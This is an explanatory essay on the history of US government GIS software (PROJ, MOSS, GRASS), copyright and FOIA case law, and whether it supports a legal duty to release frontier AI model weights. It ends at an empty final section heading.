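# Public-domain GIS software and frontier model weights: does a duty to release carry over?

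## Source code, model weights and the claim being tested

A geographic information system (GIS) is software that stores, analyses and draws map data. In the 1970s and 1980s, several US government agencies wrote GIS software for their own work. The Fish and Wildlife Service and the Bureau of Land Management built the Map Overlay and Statistical System (MOSS). The US Geological Survey wrote PROJ, a library of formulas for converting positions on the globe to positions on a flat map. The Army Corps of Engineers wrote GRASS, a general system for mapping and land analysis. People outside the agencies obtained all three, and PROJ and GRASS continue as open-source projects, whose licences let anyone use, study, change and share the code.

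The common explanation of this history is that software written by federal agencies was in the public domain because of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request a federal agency's records. Public-domain software is free of copyright, so anyone may copy, change or sell it. On this account, the agencies therefore released the software, and it became the foundation of the open-source GIS community.

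Many sources tell parts of this story. Trajectory Magazine's *An Open Frontier* calls the federal government the "unlikely grandfather" of open-source software in geospatial intelligence. The timeline in *Open Source GIS History*, from OSGeo, a foundation that supports many of today's open mapping projects, starts with MOSS in 1978. The sources vary more in their legal reasoning. The GRASS Development Team (1999), which had taken over the Army's system two years before, wrote that people had considered GRASS public domain because the government had developed it.

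The claim has a legal part, that FOIA put the software in the public domain and obliged the agencies to release it, and a historical part, that the release founded a community. Each needs its own check, since either could be true without the other. The case is some precedent for a legal duty to publish the weights of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, if a legal duty produced useful public software that lasted, but not if the agencies chose to release the software and volunteers did the rest.

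### What a GIS does

Suppose a county wants to find the fields most likely to wash into a river. It has two maps of the same valley, one of soil type and one of slope, and divides both into the same grid of squares. The county sets a rule for which squares are at risk, such as loose soil and a slope above 15 percent. The GIS applies the rule to each square and records the results on a third map. A square with loose soil and a slope of 20 percent is marked as at risk, but a flat square with loose soil and a steep square with heavy clay are not.

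That third map makes the software more than a drawing tool. Many programs can stack layers, but according to Penn State's *Map Overlay Concept*, only GIS can generate a new layer from existing ones. Analysts at the university used this ability to estimate the potential for agricultural pollution in every major watershed in Pennsylvania, combining soil and slope with watershed boundaries, land use and estimates of livestock waste.

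This works only if the squares cover the same ground, and maps from different offices often do not line up. One reason is projection, which USGS's *Geographic Information Systems* defines as a mathematical means of transferring information from the Earth's curved surface to paper or a screen. Every projection distorts something. One that keeps the shapes of the continents right, for example, gets their relative sizes wrong. A GIS therefore has to convert its layers to a common projection before comparing them, and PROJ does that conversion.

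### Source code and patches

Source code is the text that programmers write, a set of instructions in a language that people can read and that a computer can carry out after translation. PROJ's code for the Mercator projection, the familiar rectangular map of the world, is a convenient specimen. In the simple version, which treats the Earth as a perfect sphere, PROJ's *Mercator* gives the height of a point on the map as

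y = k₀ R ln tan(π/4 + φ/2)

where φ is the latitude, R the Earth's radius and k₀ a scale factor. An older version of the program has this line for it:

`xy.y = P->k0 * log(tan(FORTPI + .5 * lp.phi));`

Here `FORTPI` is a quarter of pi, `lp.phi` is the latitude, and another part of the program multiplies by the radius. The code matches the formula nearly symbol for symbol.

A reader who knows school trigonometry can work out what this line does without running it. With a scale factor of 1, a point at 30 degrees north lands about 3,500 km above the equator on the map, and a point at 60 degrees north lands about 8,400 km above it. The second 30 degrees take up about 4,900 km on the map, compared with 3,500 km for the first, though both cover the same distance on the ground. This stretching towards the poles is why Greenland looks larger than South America, even though it has an eighth of the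 area. At the pole, the tangent goes to infinity, so a line just above tests for that case and returns an error.

Programmers change source code by editing it, and they often share only the edit, called a patch. GNU's *Merging with patch* describes the standard method, in which one program lists the differences between the old and new files and another applies that list to someone else's copy of the original.

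An exchange on PROJ's mailing list, *Plate motion models*, shows how small a patch can be. PROJ has to allow for the slow drift of the continents, and Riddell (2022), a user, could not get its results to match those of another program. Part of the discrepancy came from a PROJ data file that gave the North American plate's rate of rotation about one axis as +0.0001 instead of −0.0001. Anyone can read such a file, but an error in it remains until someone notices. Rouault (2022), a PROJ maintainer, replied 33 minutes after Riddell's message with a link to the correction and mentioned an error for the Pacific plate as well. Release 9.3.1, in December 2023, corrected another wrong sign in the same set of data, for the Eurasian plate, according to PROJ's *News* (2023).

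### Model weights

An AI model also needs ordinary source code to run, but its weights determine most of what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple connected units. A weight is the strength of one connection.

Training sets these numbers; nobody writes them by hand. For a language model, the training program typically takes a stretch of text, has the network predict the next word, and measures how far off the prediction was. It then works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction. If a weight is 0.50 and raising it would have increased the error, the program lowers it, perhaps to 0.49. The first stage, pre-training, repeats this over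 billions or trillions of examples. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, for a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital could fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Developers also fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests, and other people can use the same method to remove those refusals.

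PROJ's plate file is mostly numbers, yet a person can read it, so being numbers is not what makes model weights unreadable. The −0.0001 in that file has a name and does one job, and a user could check it against another program. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, consists of more than a hundred billion numbers. One of them may well be −0.0001 too, but it has no label that ties it to a task. It may play some part in answers about both cookery and chemistry, and its effect depends on the numbers around it. A person who wants to know whether the model will help to write a fraudulent email cannot find a line in the weights that determines this. The practical course is to put the request to the model in many different wordings and read its responses.

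This is true of present methods, with exceptions. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work inside, can recover parts of the mechanism behind some behaviours. Bengio and colleagues found, however, that developers had so far made little use of such techniques in production systems. Models are also hard to repair, for the same reason they are hard to read. A maintainer can rarely correct an unwanted behaviour by changing one sign. The usual remedy is further fine-tuning, which changes many weights at once, followed by more tests to find out what else has changed.

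Developers also differ in how much they release. A closed model's weights stay on the company's machines, and users send requests through an application or a programming interface. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model this way, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. An open-source model also includes components such as training code, data and documentation, on terms that leave people free to use, study, change and share it, though experts disagree about exactly which components a model must include to qualify. Llama does not qualify as open source because Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions and withholds the training code. The BigScience research project released BLOOM with its weights, data and code, but placed limits on its use.

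The phrase "open source" can therefore mislead when people carry it over from mapping software to AI. Anyone who downloads PROJ's source code can rebuild the whole library on a laptop. People who download a model's weights can run and fine-tune the finished model, but they cannot reproduce its training from the weights alone. For that, they would also need the data, the training code and the chips.

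### Outcomes and kinds of release

What counts as a good result from a release? Three outcomes matter here, and they need not move together.

Maintenance depends on someone to fix and extend what was released, and diagnosing a bug is only the first step. In January 2026, under the heading *Cassini-Soldner ellipsoid form bug ?*, Sumner (2026) reported that one of PROJ's projections placed a test point about 13,500 km too far north on the map. Some twelve hours later, Rouault (2026) explained that PROJ was using an approximate formula that holds only within three or four degrees of the projection's central line, and the point lay 149 degrees away. Rouault, whose standing signature reads "My software is free, but my time generally not," supposed that someone could bring over a better formula from another library. The notes for PROJ 9.8.0, which came out that March, list no such fix.

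Security concerns the faults and misuse that follow from a release, and whether anyone can repair them. Copies make repair difficult for both software and weights. An old copy of PROJ keeps its wrong sign until its owner updates it, and nobody can recall weights from the people who have downloaded them. The owners' motives may differ, though, since a surveyor will want the corrected sign but a fraudster who has stripped the safeguards from a model will not want them restored. Judging misuse fairly also requires estimating the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Bengio and colleagues warn that marginal risk is hard to estimate, and that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount, can add up to a large increase.

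Diffusion means who gains the capability, and how fast. Download counts are a poor measure of it because a person may have the file but lack the computer or the skill to use it. Wide diffusion can do good or harm. Open weights let developers with little money adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, but they also let others adapt it for crime.

Releases also differ in who decides on them. A law may require release, as when FOIA obliges an agency to hand over a requested record. A funder may make publication a condition of its contract. An agency or company may choose to publish what it has written.

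The boundary between duty and choice is sometimes blurred. The National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 requires NASA to provide for the "widest practicable and appropriate dissemination" of information about its activities, but leaves it largely to NASA to judge what is practicable and appropriate. The distinction still matters, because a program that flourished after its agency chose to publish it is weak evidence about what a mandate would do. Someone compelled to hand over a file may not document it, answer questions or issue corrections.

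The best-known open-weight releases of 2025 were voluntary. DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and Meta each chose which models to publish, when, and on what terms, and each remained free to keep its next model closed. A release mandate, a legal duty to make the weights public, would take away that freedom.

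## What United States law required agencies to release

Copyright law left the public free to copy what federal employees wrote, and a separate statute, FOIA, let people ask for records that an agency held. The usual account merges the two when it credits FOIA with putting the mapping software in the public domain. Neither statute made an agency publish its software, improve it or answer questions about it.

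### Permission to copy and access to records

Under section 105 of title 17 of the US Code, copyright protection "is not available for any work of the United States Government", though the government may hold copyrights that others transfer to it (*Subject matter of copyright*, 2001). A government work is one that an officer or employee prepares as part of official duties. According to Authors Alliance's *The World's Most Prolific Public Domain Publisher (Sec. 105)* (2026), such a work is in the US public domain immediately and irrevocably. Code that a Geological Survey employee wrote as part of the job was therefore free of US copyright as soon as it was written, even if the agency never released it.

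In its 1976 report, which the Code reprints, the House committee explained that employees cannot claim copyright in a work covered by section 105 or stop anyone from distributing it. Nor can the government use copyright to stop the employees from distributing it themselves. These rules limit what people can forbid, but the committee added no duty to release anything. An agency could withhold a program indefinitely without violating section 105.

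The committee also declined to ban copyright in works that contractors and grantees produce with public money. Opponents had complained that the public would pay a "double subsidy", while supporters answered that private organisations need a reason to create and distribute their work. The committee left each agency to decide, and assumed that an agency would withhold the copyright when it hired an outsider merely to do what its own staff could have done. The rule against copyright in government works also does not apply abroad. Most other governments hold copyright in their own works, and the committee saw no reason why the United States should not do the same in foreign countries. In principle, the government could therefore charge for a licence abroad to a program that anyone in the United States may copy. Congress amended the section in 2019, but the exception in the U.S. Code (2019) covers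 only scholarly writing by civilian faculty at twelve military schools.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires an agency to supply any record that someone requests unless one of nine exemptions applies. These cover such things as classified information, trade secrets and internal deliberations. An agency that refuses a request must justify the refusal, and a court can order release.

The duty is narrow, though. In *Cleary, Gottlieb, Steen & Hamilton v. DHHS* (1993), a dispute over health research, Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarised its limits. An agency need not create a document that does not exist or send out updates unasked. Quoting an earlier ruling, Richey wrote that a requester "must take the agency records as he finds them." Someone who obtained a mapping program this way had no claim to a manual that the agency had never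 written, and would have to file another request for next year's version. In 1996 Congress required agencies to post released records that other people are likely to want, but the mapping programs had reached the public years before.

Loose use of the term "public domain" may have contributed to confusion between the two statutes. In its FOIA regulation (Code of Federal Regulations, 1999), the Army described nonexempt records that it had released as "in the public domain". The phrase cannot mean that every such record was free of copyright because, as the House committee noted, a private work keeps its copyright even when the government publishes it.

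### Was software a record at all?

FOIA applies to "agency records", which Congress had not defined. While the Army was distributing GRASS, officials disagreed about whether computer programs counted as agency records. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, called the status of software "uncertain" in *The Freedom of Information Act in an Electronic Age* (1988). Few agencies mentioned software in their regulations, and practice varied with the program's function, its commercial potential and the agency's attitude to openness.

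The Justice Department asked agencies whether software was a record under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Of the 70 whose answers appear in its *Department of Justice Report on "Electronic Record" FOIA Issues, Part II* (1990), 22 thought it was in at least some circumstances, 13 thought it was not, and 35 took no position. The Interior Department, parent of the agencies behind MOSS and PROJ, said yes. So did Veterans Affairs, which released its hospital records system, VistA, through FOIA. NASA said no, because it considered a program a "working tool", to be treated like the computer it runs on. The Defense Department said software could be a record, but only if it was a primary source of information about the department's own organisation, policies or decisions. The Navy compared other software to a looseleaf binder or a filing cabinet.

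The Defense Department objected to giving away a "valuable, commercially exploitable resource" for the small fees that FOIA allowed. The Justice Department replied that no agency had identified a legal basis for protecting the government's own commercial interest in software, and under section 105 the government had no copyright to assert.

Under the Army's 1991 regulation, source code and other software were "normally" not agency records. The exceptions were "rare", and the Army's examples were data that nobody could extract without the program and a model that itself revealed how the department worked, such as one for forecasting its budget. GRASS was a general tool for analysing whatever maps a user loaded, so it seems to fit the rule much better than the exceptions. If someone had requested GRASS under FOIA, the Army would have had a respectable argument for refusing, but it distributed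 the program anyway.

When Congress amended FOIA in 1996, it defined a record to include information in electronic form but did not mention software (U.S. Department of Justice, 1996). The Defense Department Inspector General's regulations still contained the same exclusion (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The Army withdrew its separate regulation in April 2018 (Federal Register, *The Freedom of Information Act Program*, 2018).

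### The request for CLERVER

On 8 December 1993 John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked the Department of Energy for CLERVER, video-conferencing software that let people in different places work on the same technical drawing. He also wanted the source code and documentation, and planned to put everything on the Internet. The program came from Sandia National Laboratories, which the government owned and Sandia Corporation, a private company, ran under contract. The Department refused, and Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California upheld the refusal in *Gilmore v. US Dept. of Energy* (1998).

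Orrick first considered whether the Department controlled CLERVER. An agency record is something that an agency has created or obtained and that it controls when the request arrives. Sandia's contract allowed it to ask for the rights to anything it made and intended to commercialise. The Department had agreed to such a request for CLERVER on 2 July 1993, five months before Gilmore's request, and had kept only a licence to use the program for government purposes. The Department could not lawfully give copies to the public, so in Orrick's view it did not control the program.

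Sandia was not an agency either. AT&T owned the company outright when Sandia developed CLERVER, and Lockheed Martin owned it by the time of the ruling. Its staff were not federal employees. The Department reviewed Sandia's performance and could eventually replace it, but did not supervise its day-to-day work.

Orrick then held that CLERVER would not have been a record even if the Department had owned it, because it revealed nothing about how the Department was organised or made decisions. This reasoning is open to doubt, and Orrick conceded in a footnote that the limit appears nowhere in the statute. One of the precedents was *SDC Development v. Mathews* (1976), in which an appeals court refused a company cheap access to a medical database that a government library was selling for $50,000. The Department of Justice itself called that decision "aberrational" in 1990, and thought it was better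 explained by the separate statute under which the library charged for its services. If Orrick was right, however, GRASS would also have been outside FOIA, since a tool for overlaying maps reveals little about how the Army makes decisions.

The remaining issue was Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency has obtained from outside the government. Sandia had received about $164,000 in royalties from one licensee, along with a portable computer worth $62,000. Orrick reasoned that nobody would pay for a program that was free on the Internet, and that companies would be less willing to develop technology with the government if FOIA could expose the results. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1998) called this the first case to expressly recognise the competitive harm of disclosing commercially valuable copyrighted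 software.

Gilmore's request for the technical documentation also failed, although the government had owned it from the start. Orrick ruled that the Department could no longer distribute the documents once Sandia held the copyright, and that Exemption 4 would have protected them anyway.

A company in Sandia's position would probably find Exemption 4 easier to use today. Orrick had asked whether disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain similar information in the future. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped the substantial harm requirement. Commercial information now counts as confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

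### Programs that were records

Richey had ruled differently on software in *Cleary, Gottlieb*, more than four years before Orrick's ruling. The law firm Cleary, Gottlieb represented a Japanese maker of L-tryptophan, a dietary supplement that health authorities had linked to a rare illness. Patients had filed more than a thousand lawsuits against the maker and other sellers. The firm wanted the material behind a government study of impurities in the supplement, including the programs that the lead researcher, Rossanne Philen, had written to analyse the data.

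Government lawyers argued that a program is merely a list of instructions for handling data. Richey accepted that this might be true of a word processor, but he found that Philen's programs were records because they were "uniquely suited" to their database and their design preserved information about the study. The firm still did not get them, because Richey also held that Exemption 5, which covers internal deliberation, protected them. Philen had kept rewriting the programs as the team's hypotheses changed, so Richey concluded that they revealed the researchers' thinking.

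A later request, made in August 2018, succeeded. Environmental groups asked the Environmental Protection Agency for OMEGA, a program that forecasts how carmakers will respond to a new emissions standard. The agency eventually released three of the four parts they wanted, but withheld the core model as deliberative. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2020), the Second Circuit appeals court likened the core model to a specialised calculator, because staff put their assumptions into separate input files and the program ran the same algorithms on any input. The court reasoned that releasing the model would show what tools the agency had, but not why officials had built them or whether they used them. According to The Climate Litigation Database's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, the lower court then gave the agency until 7 June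 2020 to produce the model.

FOIA can therefore compel an agency to release software, though in this case it took almost two years and an appeal. The agency had published five versions of OMEGA over the previous decade and used to send the current one to anyone who asked, so the groups needed a court only after it stopped cooperating.

### Later duties to share code

A FOIA case starts with a request from someone who already knows what to ask for. In August 2016 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued the Federal Source Code Policy, which was meant to get code released without waiting for requests. Agencies had to make new custom-developed code, which they wrote themselves or paid contractors to write, available for reuse across the government. Under a three-year pilot, each agency also had to release at least 20 percent of this code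 to the public as open source. Agencies could largely choose which 20 percent to release, and the policy exempted national security systems. The pilot was to end in August 2019 unless the Office extended it.

Congress wrote only part of this into law. The SHARE IT Act of December 2024 requires agencies to share custom-developed code with one another and to publish metadata describing that code. The public may learn from the metadata that a program exists, but the Act gives them no right to the code. It exempts classified code and national security systems. Its duties began to apply in mid-2025 and include no 20 percent target, so in 2026 agencies owe this statutory duty mainly to other agencies.

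Neither measure fits model weights well, because both concern source code. A training script is source code, but the file of numbers it produces is not. Separate federal rules deal with the sharing of AI models.

### Whether weights have a copyright to lose

Section 105 removed a copyright that mapping software would otherwise have had. Model weights are less certain to qualify for copyright in the first place. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court refused protection to the alphabetical listings in a telephone directory because copyright requires originality, not effort. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a work must have a human author to be copyrighted. Both decisions count against copyright in weights, because nobody chooses the individual numbers in a model and the money developers spend finding them does not make them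 original.

The opposing argument relies on the law's broad definition of a computer program. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Electronic Record FOIA Principles* (1994) paraphrased it as a set of statements or instructions for use "directly or indirectly in a computer" to bring about a certain result. Weights govern what a computer does, and the people who choose the training data, design the network and fine-tune the model exercise judgement that affects every number. A court would have to decide whether that judgement is close enough to the finished file to count as authorship, which remains an open question in the United States.

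If weights have no copyright, section 105 makes no difference to them. Anyone who lawfully obtained a copy could pass it on, regardless of who trained the model, unless a contract or trade-secret law prevented it. Licence conditions such as Meta's would be hard to enforce against people who had never agreed to them. A closed model would then stay closed because its developer holds the file, so the important legal question would be access to that file.

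### Three requests for weights

No court appears to have ruled on a FOIA request for model weights, so how FOIA applies to them has to be inferred from the software cases. Two requests concerning AI sought documents, not weights. In August 2026, the Protect Democracy Project's *Combined FOIA Requests* asked the Commerce Department for records on the oversight of frontier models, including the text of a voluntary framework for reviewing them before release. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* reports that a request about a $109,490 contract for a generative AI tool returned whole pages of redactions.

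Suppose Geological Survey employees train a language model at work to answer questions about land and water, and someone requests the weights. Section 105 would rule out US copyright in them, whatever courts decide about weights in general, though the government might claim protection abroad. The Survey made the weights and controls them, so the dispute would be over whether they are a record or a tool. The Survey could argue that a general question-answering program is no more a record than a filing cabinet is. The requester could reply that the weights, like Philen's programs, preserve information about the data behind them. The requester's case would be stronger if officials used the model to make decisions. The Justice Department proposed in its 1994 principles that software made entirely at government expense should be open to FOIA unless an exemption applied, which supports the requester,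 but the principles were only proposals.

To withhold a model it thought dangerous, an agency would need an exemption that covered it. Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. Exemption 3 covers material that another statute protects, as one does for certain technical data held by the Defense Department. A model trained for weapons work might well qualify under either. An unclassified civilian model would be harder to withhold merely because someone could misuse it. In 1990 the Justice Department suggested that Exemption 2 could protect software whose release would help people evade the law, but in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011) the Supreme Court limited that exemption to personnel matters. Exemption 4 applies to information from outside the government, so it would not protect the Survey's own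 work. The Survey might have a stronger case under the exemptions for internal deliberation and personal privacy if the model could be made to repeat memos or personal files from its training data.

If a contractor trained the same model at a national laboratory, the result would depend on the contract and the date of the request. If the Energy Department has already let the contractor claim the rights, *Gilmore* supports refusing the request. If it has not, and the contract makes the weights government property, they can be an agency record even while they are stored on the contractor's machines. Under a rule it published in December 1994, the Department will release such records. If the contractor certifies that disclosure would damage their commercial value, however, the Department releases them only if it has them in its own possession and no exemption applies.

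The doubt about copyright matters here too. Orrick found that the Department lacked control of CLERVER largely because Sandia alone had the right to distribute it under copyright law. A contractor whose weights had no copyright would have to rely on the terms of the contract or on Exemption 4. The Department could avoid the argument by requiring publication in the contract, a solution the House committee pointed to in 1976.

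FOIA applies only to agencies, so it does not cover a private company that trains the model with its own money. This is true even if officials use the model through an online service, because FOIA covers only records that an agency has obtained, and the weights never leave the company. If the company lent government testers a copy, the agency would have the file, but the terms of the loan would probably deny it control, as Sandia's licence did. Even if they did not, the company could invoke Exemption 4, since developers of closed models guard their weights as trade secrets. To make such a company publish its weights, Congress would have to pass a law that binds private developers directly.

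## GRASS: the Army's mapping system

The Army Corps of Engineers wrote GRASS, the Geographic Resources Analysis Support System, because one of its laboratories could not afford to buy a GIS. The Construction Engineering Research Laboratory (CERL) in Champaign, Illinois, had about 200 staff, and in 1978 a few of them were experimenting with computer maps. *GRASS Roots* (Westervelt, 2004) is the fullest first-hand account. James Westervelt, later the lead developer of GRASS, recalls that the group had chosen ARC/INFO, a commercial system from the Environmental Systems Research Institute (ESRI), and twice invited the head of the company to the laboratory. The software cost $15,000, and the minicomputer to run it another $60,000.

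The researchers tried to raise money for ESRI's software by showing Army bases what a GIS could do. Westervelt moved a small program from a master's thesis onto a cheap microcomputer with 32 kilobytes of memory. The demonstration brought in some money from the environmental office at Fort Hood, Texas, but too little to buy ESRI's product, so CERL wrote its own system for the base. Users there connected by telephone line to a computer in Illinois, which proved impractical. For the next customer, Fort McClellan in Alabama, CERL put a computer on the site. By 1984 the group had 20 programs and several interested bases, and no longer needed ESRI's software. It packaged the programs under the name GRASS.

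An older history on the website of IIT Kanpur, an Indian engineering institute, gives a different reason for the project. In that version, Bill Goran of CERL surveyed the systems on the market, expecting to recommend one, and was surprised to find none that suited environmental analysis. The two accounts can be reconciled. Westervelt thought ARC/INFO was the most capable GIS of its day, but it stored maps as outlines, which suit roads and buildings, and could do very little with grids of squares. Grids suit the soil and vegetation that the Army's land managers had to deal with, because these seldom have sharp edges.

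### Why CERL opened the code

Money also explains why CERL shared its code. Its staff understood that their customers, the environmental offices of military bases, would never pay enough to finish the system. The staff therefore put a significant part of their effort into enabling outsiders to write the missing programs.

GRASS had a model in Unix, the operating system it ran on. Bell Laboratories developed Unix for its own use. The government did not allow its parent company, AT&T, to sell Unix, so the company shared it with anyone interested. University computer scientists then contributed large amounts of free software. The legal restriction helped produce shared code, although it only banned sales and did not require release.

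CERL began open distribution in 1985 with GRASS 1.0, according to Westervelt's (1991) table of versions. Its staff's work carried no copyright, so the laboratory didn't have to draft a licence or negotiate a fee. But CERL itself decided to send out tapes. Neither Westervelt nor the project's histories mention a FOIA request.

### The work around the code

A tape of source code would have been of little use to a park ranger. CERL and its partners spent much of the next decade building what users needed besides the code.

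Perhaps 30 people came to the first users' meeting, at Fort Hood in 1985, to give talks and swap software. A different group of users hosted the meeting each year, and by 1993 the hosts included the FBI. Jim Hinthorn, a geologist at Central Washington University, started offering classes, and other universities later developed their own courses. Thirteen organisations were providing training by 1993. A newsletter, *GRASSClippings*, told users about new programs and one another's work.

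In 1986 Goran set up an interagency steering committee, whose members included Army bases, the National Park Service, universities and a farmland conservation group. The committee met twice a year to review progress and discuss what to do next, but CERL kept final responsibility. The Park Service and the Soil Conservation Service chose GRASS as their main or only GIS and spent their own money on testing and improving it. According to the IIT Kanpur history, they considered this a bargain because they had more influence over GRASS than they could have had over any other system.

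In 1987 CERL issued the first documentation that explained how to write new GRASS programs without help from the original developers, and some sites began to make their own enhancements. Outsiders could add tools without putting other users' maps at risk, because new contributions first went into a directory for untested work. The more reliable ones moved to a second directory for one full release cycle, while users reported faults, before the corrected code joined the main system.

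Westervelt had more trouble with managers than with programmers. Many managers thought of software as a physical product that could be finished, and they expected each release to end the spending. Westervelt had to choose the right moment to tell them that another version was needed to fix known bugs. It took years to persuade some of them that software without a next release is more likely "dead" than "done".

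### How far GRASS spread

The 1991 table lists about 20 GRASS sites in 1985, several dozen in 1986, several hundred in 1987 and about 1,000 in 1988. Westervelt later put the 1987 figure at only about 100. The table was made closer to the events, but it is not entirely serious, since its entry for GRASS 4.0 reads "Distribution to every household". Even by the lower figure, the number of sites grew about fivefold from 1985 to 1987.

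These are counts of places that received the software, not of people who used it. Counting became harder after 1989, when CERL put version 3.1 on the Internet and anyone with a connection could copy it.

The sources also differ on other dates. Westervelt's 2004 account dates GRASS 4.0 to 1990, but the 1991 table and the release list on the GRASS website give 1991. The list dates version 4.1 to 1993, while the history on the same website gives 1992. Sources date an award from the Urban and Regional Information Systems Association to either 1986 or 1988. Only the date of version 4.1 matters much here, because it was the Army's last full release and marks the start of a long gap.

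Around 1990, federal agencies made up about 40 percent of GRASS users. Private users and educational institutions made up 25 percent each, and state and local governments and foreign users 5 percent each. A directory published that year listed more than 60 companies that sold GRASS training, support, data or complete systems. CERL had more than 20 people developing, supporting and running the software.

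By 1993 GRASS had 200 user programs and about 300,000 lines of code, and programmers at 15 locations were working on it. It came with companion programs from the Geological Survey, the Forest Service and the University of Washington. Users included the Spanish and Australian armies, Quebec's electricity company and Kenya's national park service. But most of the companies in the business sold services around GRASS and relied on the Army to develop and maintain it.

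### The vendors' complaint and the search for an heir

Commercial GIS companies objected that the federal government was competing with them unfairly, and Helena Mitasova and Markus Neteler write in *GRASS as Open Source Free Software GIS* (2004) that the companies pushed for an end to the funding on these grounds. Mitasova and Neteler later became central to the project, so their account is not neutral, but Westervelt and the IIT Kanpur history also report the complaint. The complaint had some merit, because a company that must recover its costs from customers cannot match a price of zero, and some of its taxes support the rival product. On the other hand, GRASS had started from a need that the market did not meet at a price CERL could pay, and some developers of other systems reputedly borrowed freely from its code.

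Computers and commercial software became cheap enough for offices that could not have afforded ESRI's software in 1980 to buy it. Vendors also added the grid analysis that had set GRASS apart. CERL released new versions of GRASS less often, which gave users another reason to switch.

In 1989 the steering committee considered handing the whole system to industry through three cooperative agreements, under which companies would take over design, maintenance and support. It listed what it wanted from the agreements and concluded that GRASS was already meeting those goals without them. The committee also could not easily reconcile the companies' demand for ownership with its own wish to keep the software in the public domain. Without exclusive rights, a company that paid for an improvement could not have stopped a competitor from selling it.

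CERL tried again in 1992, this time through a cooperative agreement with a non-profit, the Open GRASS Foundation, which replaced the steering committee as coordinator. The foundation's chairman, David Schell, recalled in a GCN interview, *David Schell* (2007), that the Corps had asked him to take GRASS into the private sector. The history published by OGC, the foundation's successor, credits the GRASS user community with starting it, but according to the IIT Kanpur history, CERL created the foundation and paid for it at first, to cut the cost of supporting the public version.

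The foundation ran two more user conferences but had trouble raising money. Schell had meanwhile come to see a larger problem: GIS programs from different makers could not exchange data reliably. GRASS had an open data format, but that did not make other companies' products compatible with it. The foundation changed its name and purpose, and its successor, the Open GIS Consortium, held its first board meeting in September 1994 with eight charter members, including CERL and Intergraph, a commercial vendor. Now called the Open Geospatial Consortium (OGC), it writes standards that let mapping programs work together. By OGC's count, there are more than 150 of these standards, used in hundreds of commercial and open-source products.

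By that measure the venture succeeded, and public money spent on GRASS led indirectly to something the whole industry uses. But within about two years, GRASS itself lost the organization that had newly taken responsibility for it.

### The Army leaves

In early 1996 CERL announced that it would stop developing public-domain software for GRASS and end all its work on the system by the spring. Its notice, *Corps Lab Ends GRASS Development*, quotes Goran on the reasons. He said that the market had lagged well behind the Army's requirements when the work began. Since then GRASS had influenced the market, many vendors offered good grid analysis, and GIS suppliers had become "a mature industry fully capable of meeting the Army's needs."

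The notice does not mention the complaint about unfair competition, so it is unclear how much the complaint contributed. CERL had already drafted an agreement with ESRI, whose software it once could not afford, and was seeking others with Intergraph and LAS, a Canadian company that sold a version of GRASS for personal computers. Under the agreements, CERL would tell these firms what military bases needed, and the firms would supply it.

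For everyone else, CERL promised one last release on the Internet, containing whatever improvements it had paid for by then. CERL would provide no printed documentation, tutorials or user support. The source code remained free for anyone to download, copy and change.

Mitasova and Neteler write that GRASS lost most of its support in this period as people moved to commercial products. Improvements did not reach the public in any coordinated way. For example, Irina Johnson and Michael Shapiro at CERL had worked on converting the system to handle decimal numbers, not just whole ones, which meant reworking every program. This would have greatly helped anyone studying rainfall or elevation, but users could not get it in a finished release.

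Westervelt considered LAS's product probably the best interface to GRASS anyone had made, but the company eventually set it aside for a more lucrative product.

### Baylor, Hannover and the change of licence

Mitasova and Bill Brown continued to write GRASS programs at a University of Illinois laboratory that CERL had helped create, and other universities used the system for research. Then Bruce Byers of Baylor University in Texas called Westervelt with a plan to make Baylor the new home of GRASS. Westervelt and others gathered the good work that CERL had never released, and Byers's group turned it into version 4.2. It came out in December 1997 and was the first release in four years.

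Neteler, at the University of Hannover in Germany, began working with Byers, and releases immediately became more frequent. The release list shows 21 versions of GRASS 4.2.1 in 1998, six of them in January.

None of this required the Army's permission, and the new team paid nothing for 300,000 lines of code. But once the developers were working without government money, it bothered them that anyone could just as freely take their improvements, build them into a closed product and give nothing back. In October 1999 the GRASS Development Team announced that it needed "a way to protect the developers" and was moving to the GNU General Public License (GPL). The GPL lets people use, change and sell a program, but anyone who distributes a modified version must make its source code available on the same terms.

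The new licence relied on copyright, which the original code did not have. It could cover what the new team had added, but anyone may still use the Army's old versions without conditions. The older code's public-domain status was also not entirely clear, because universities and contractors had written parts of GRASS, and section 105 does not cover their work. The team admitted in its announcement that the licensing problem had never been quite resolved.

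Mitasova and Neteler call the GPL the turning point in the recent history of GRASS and report that it was still attracting developers more than three years later. Its effect is difficult to separate from that of a server that the company Intevation set up in December 1999. The server recorded every edit to the source code, which the team had previously managed mainly by hand, and let programmers in different countries work on the same files. Some developers may have come because of the licence and others because taking part had become much easier. In 2002 the project held an international conference in Trento, Italy, with participants from 22 countries.

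### Who maintains GRASS now

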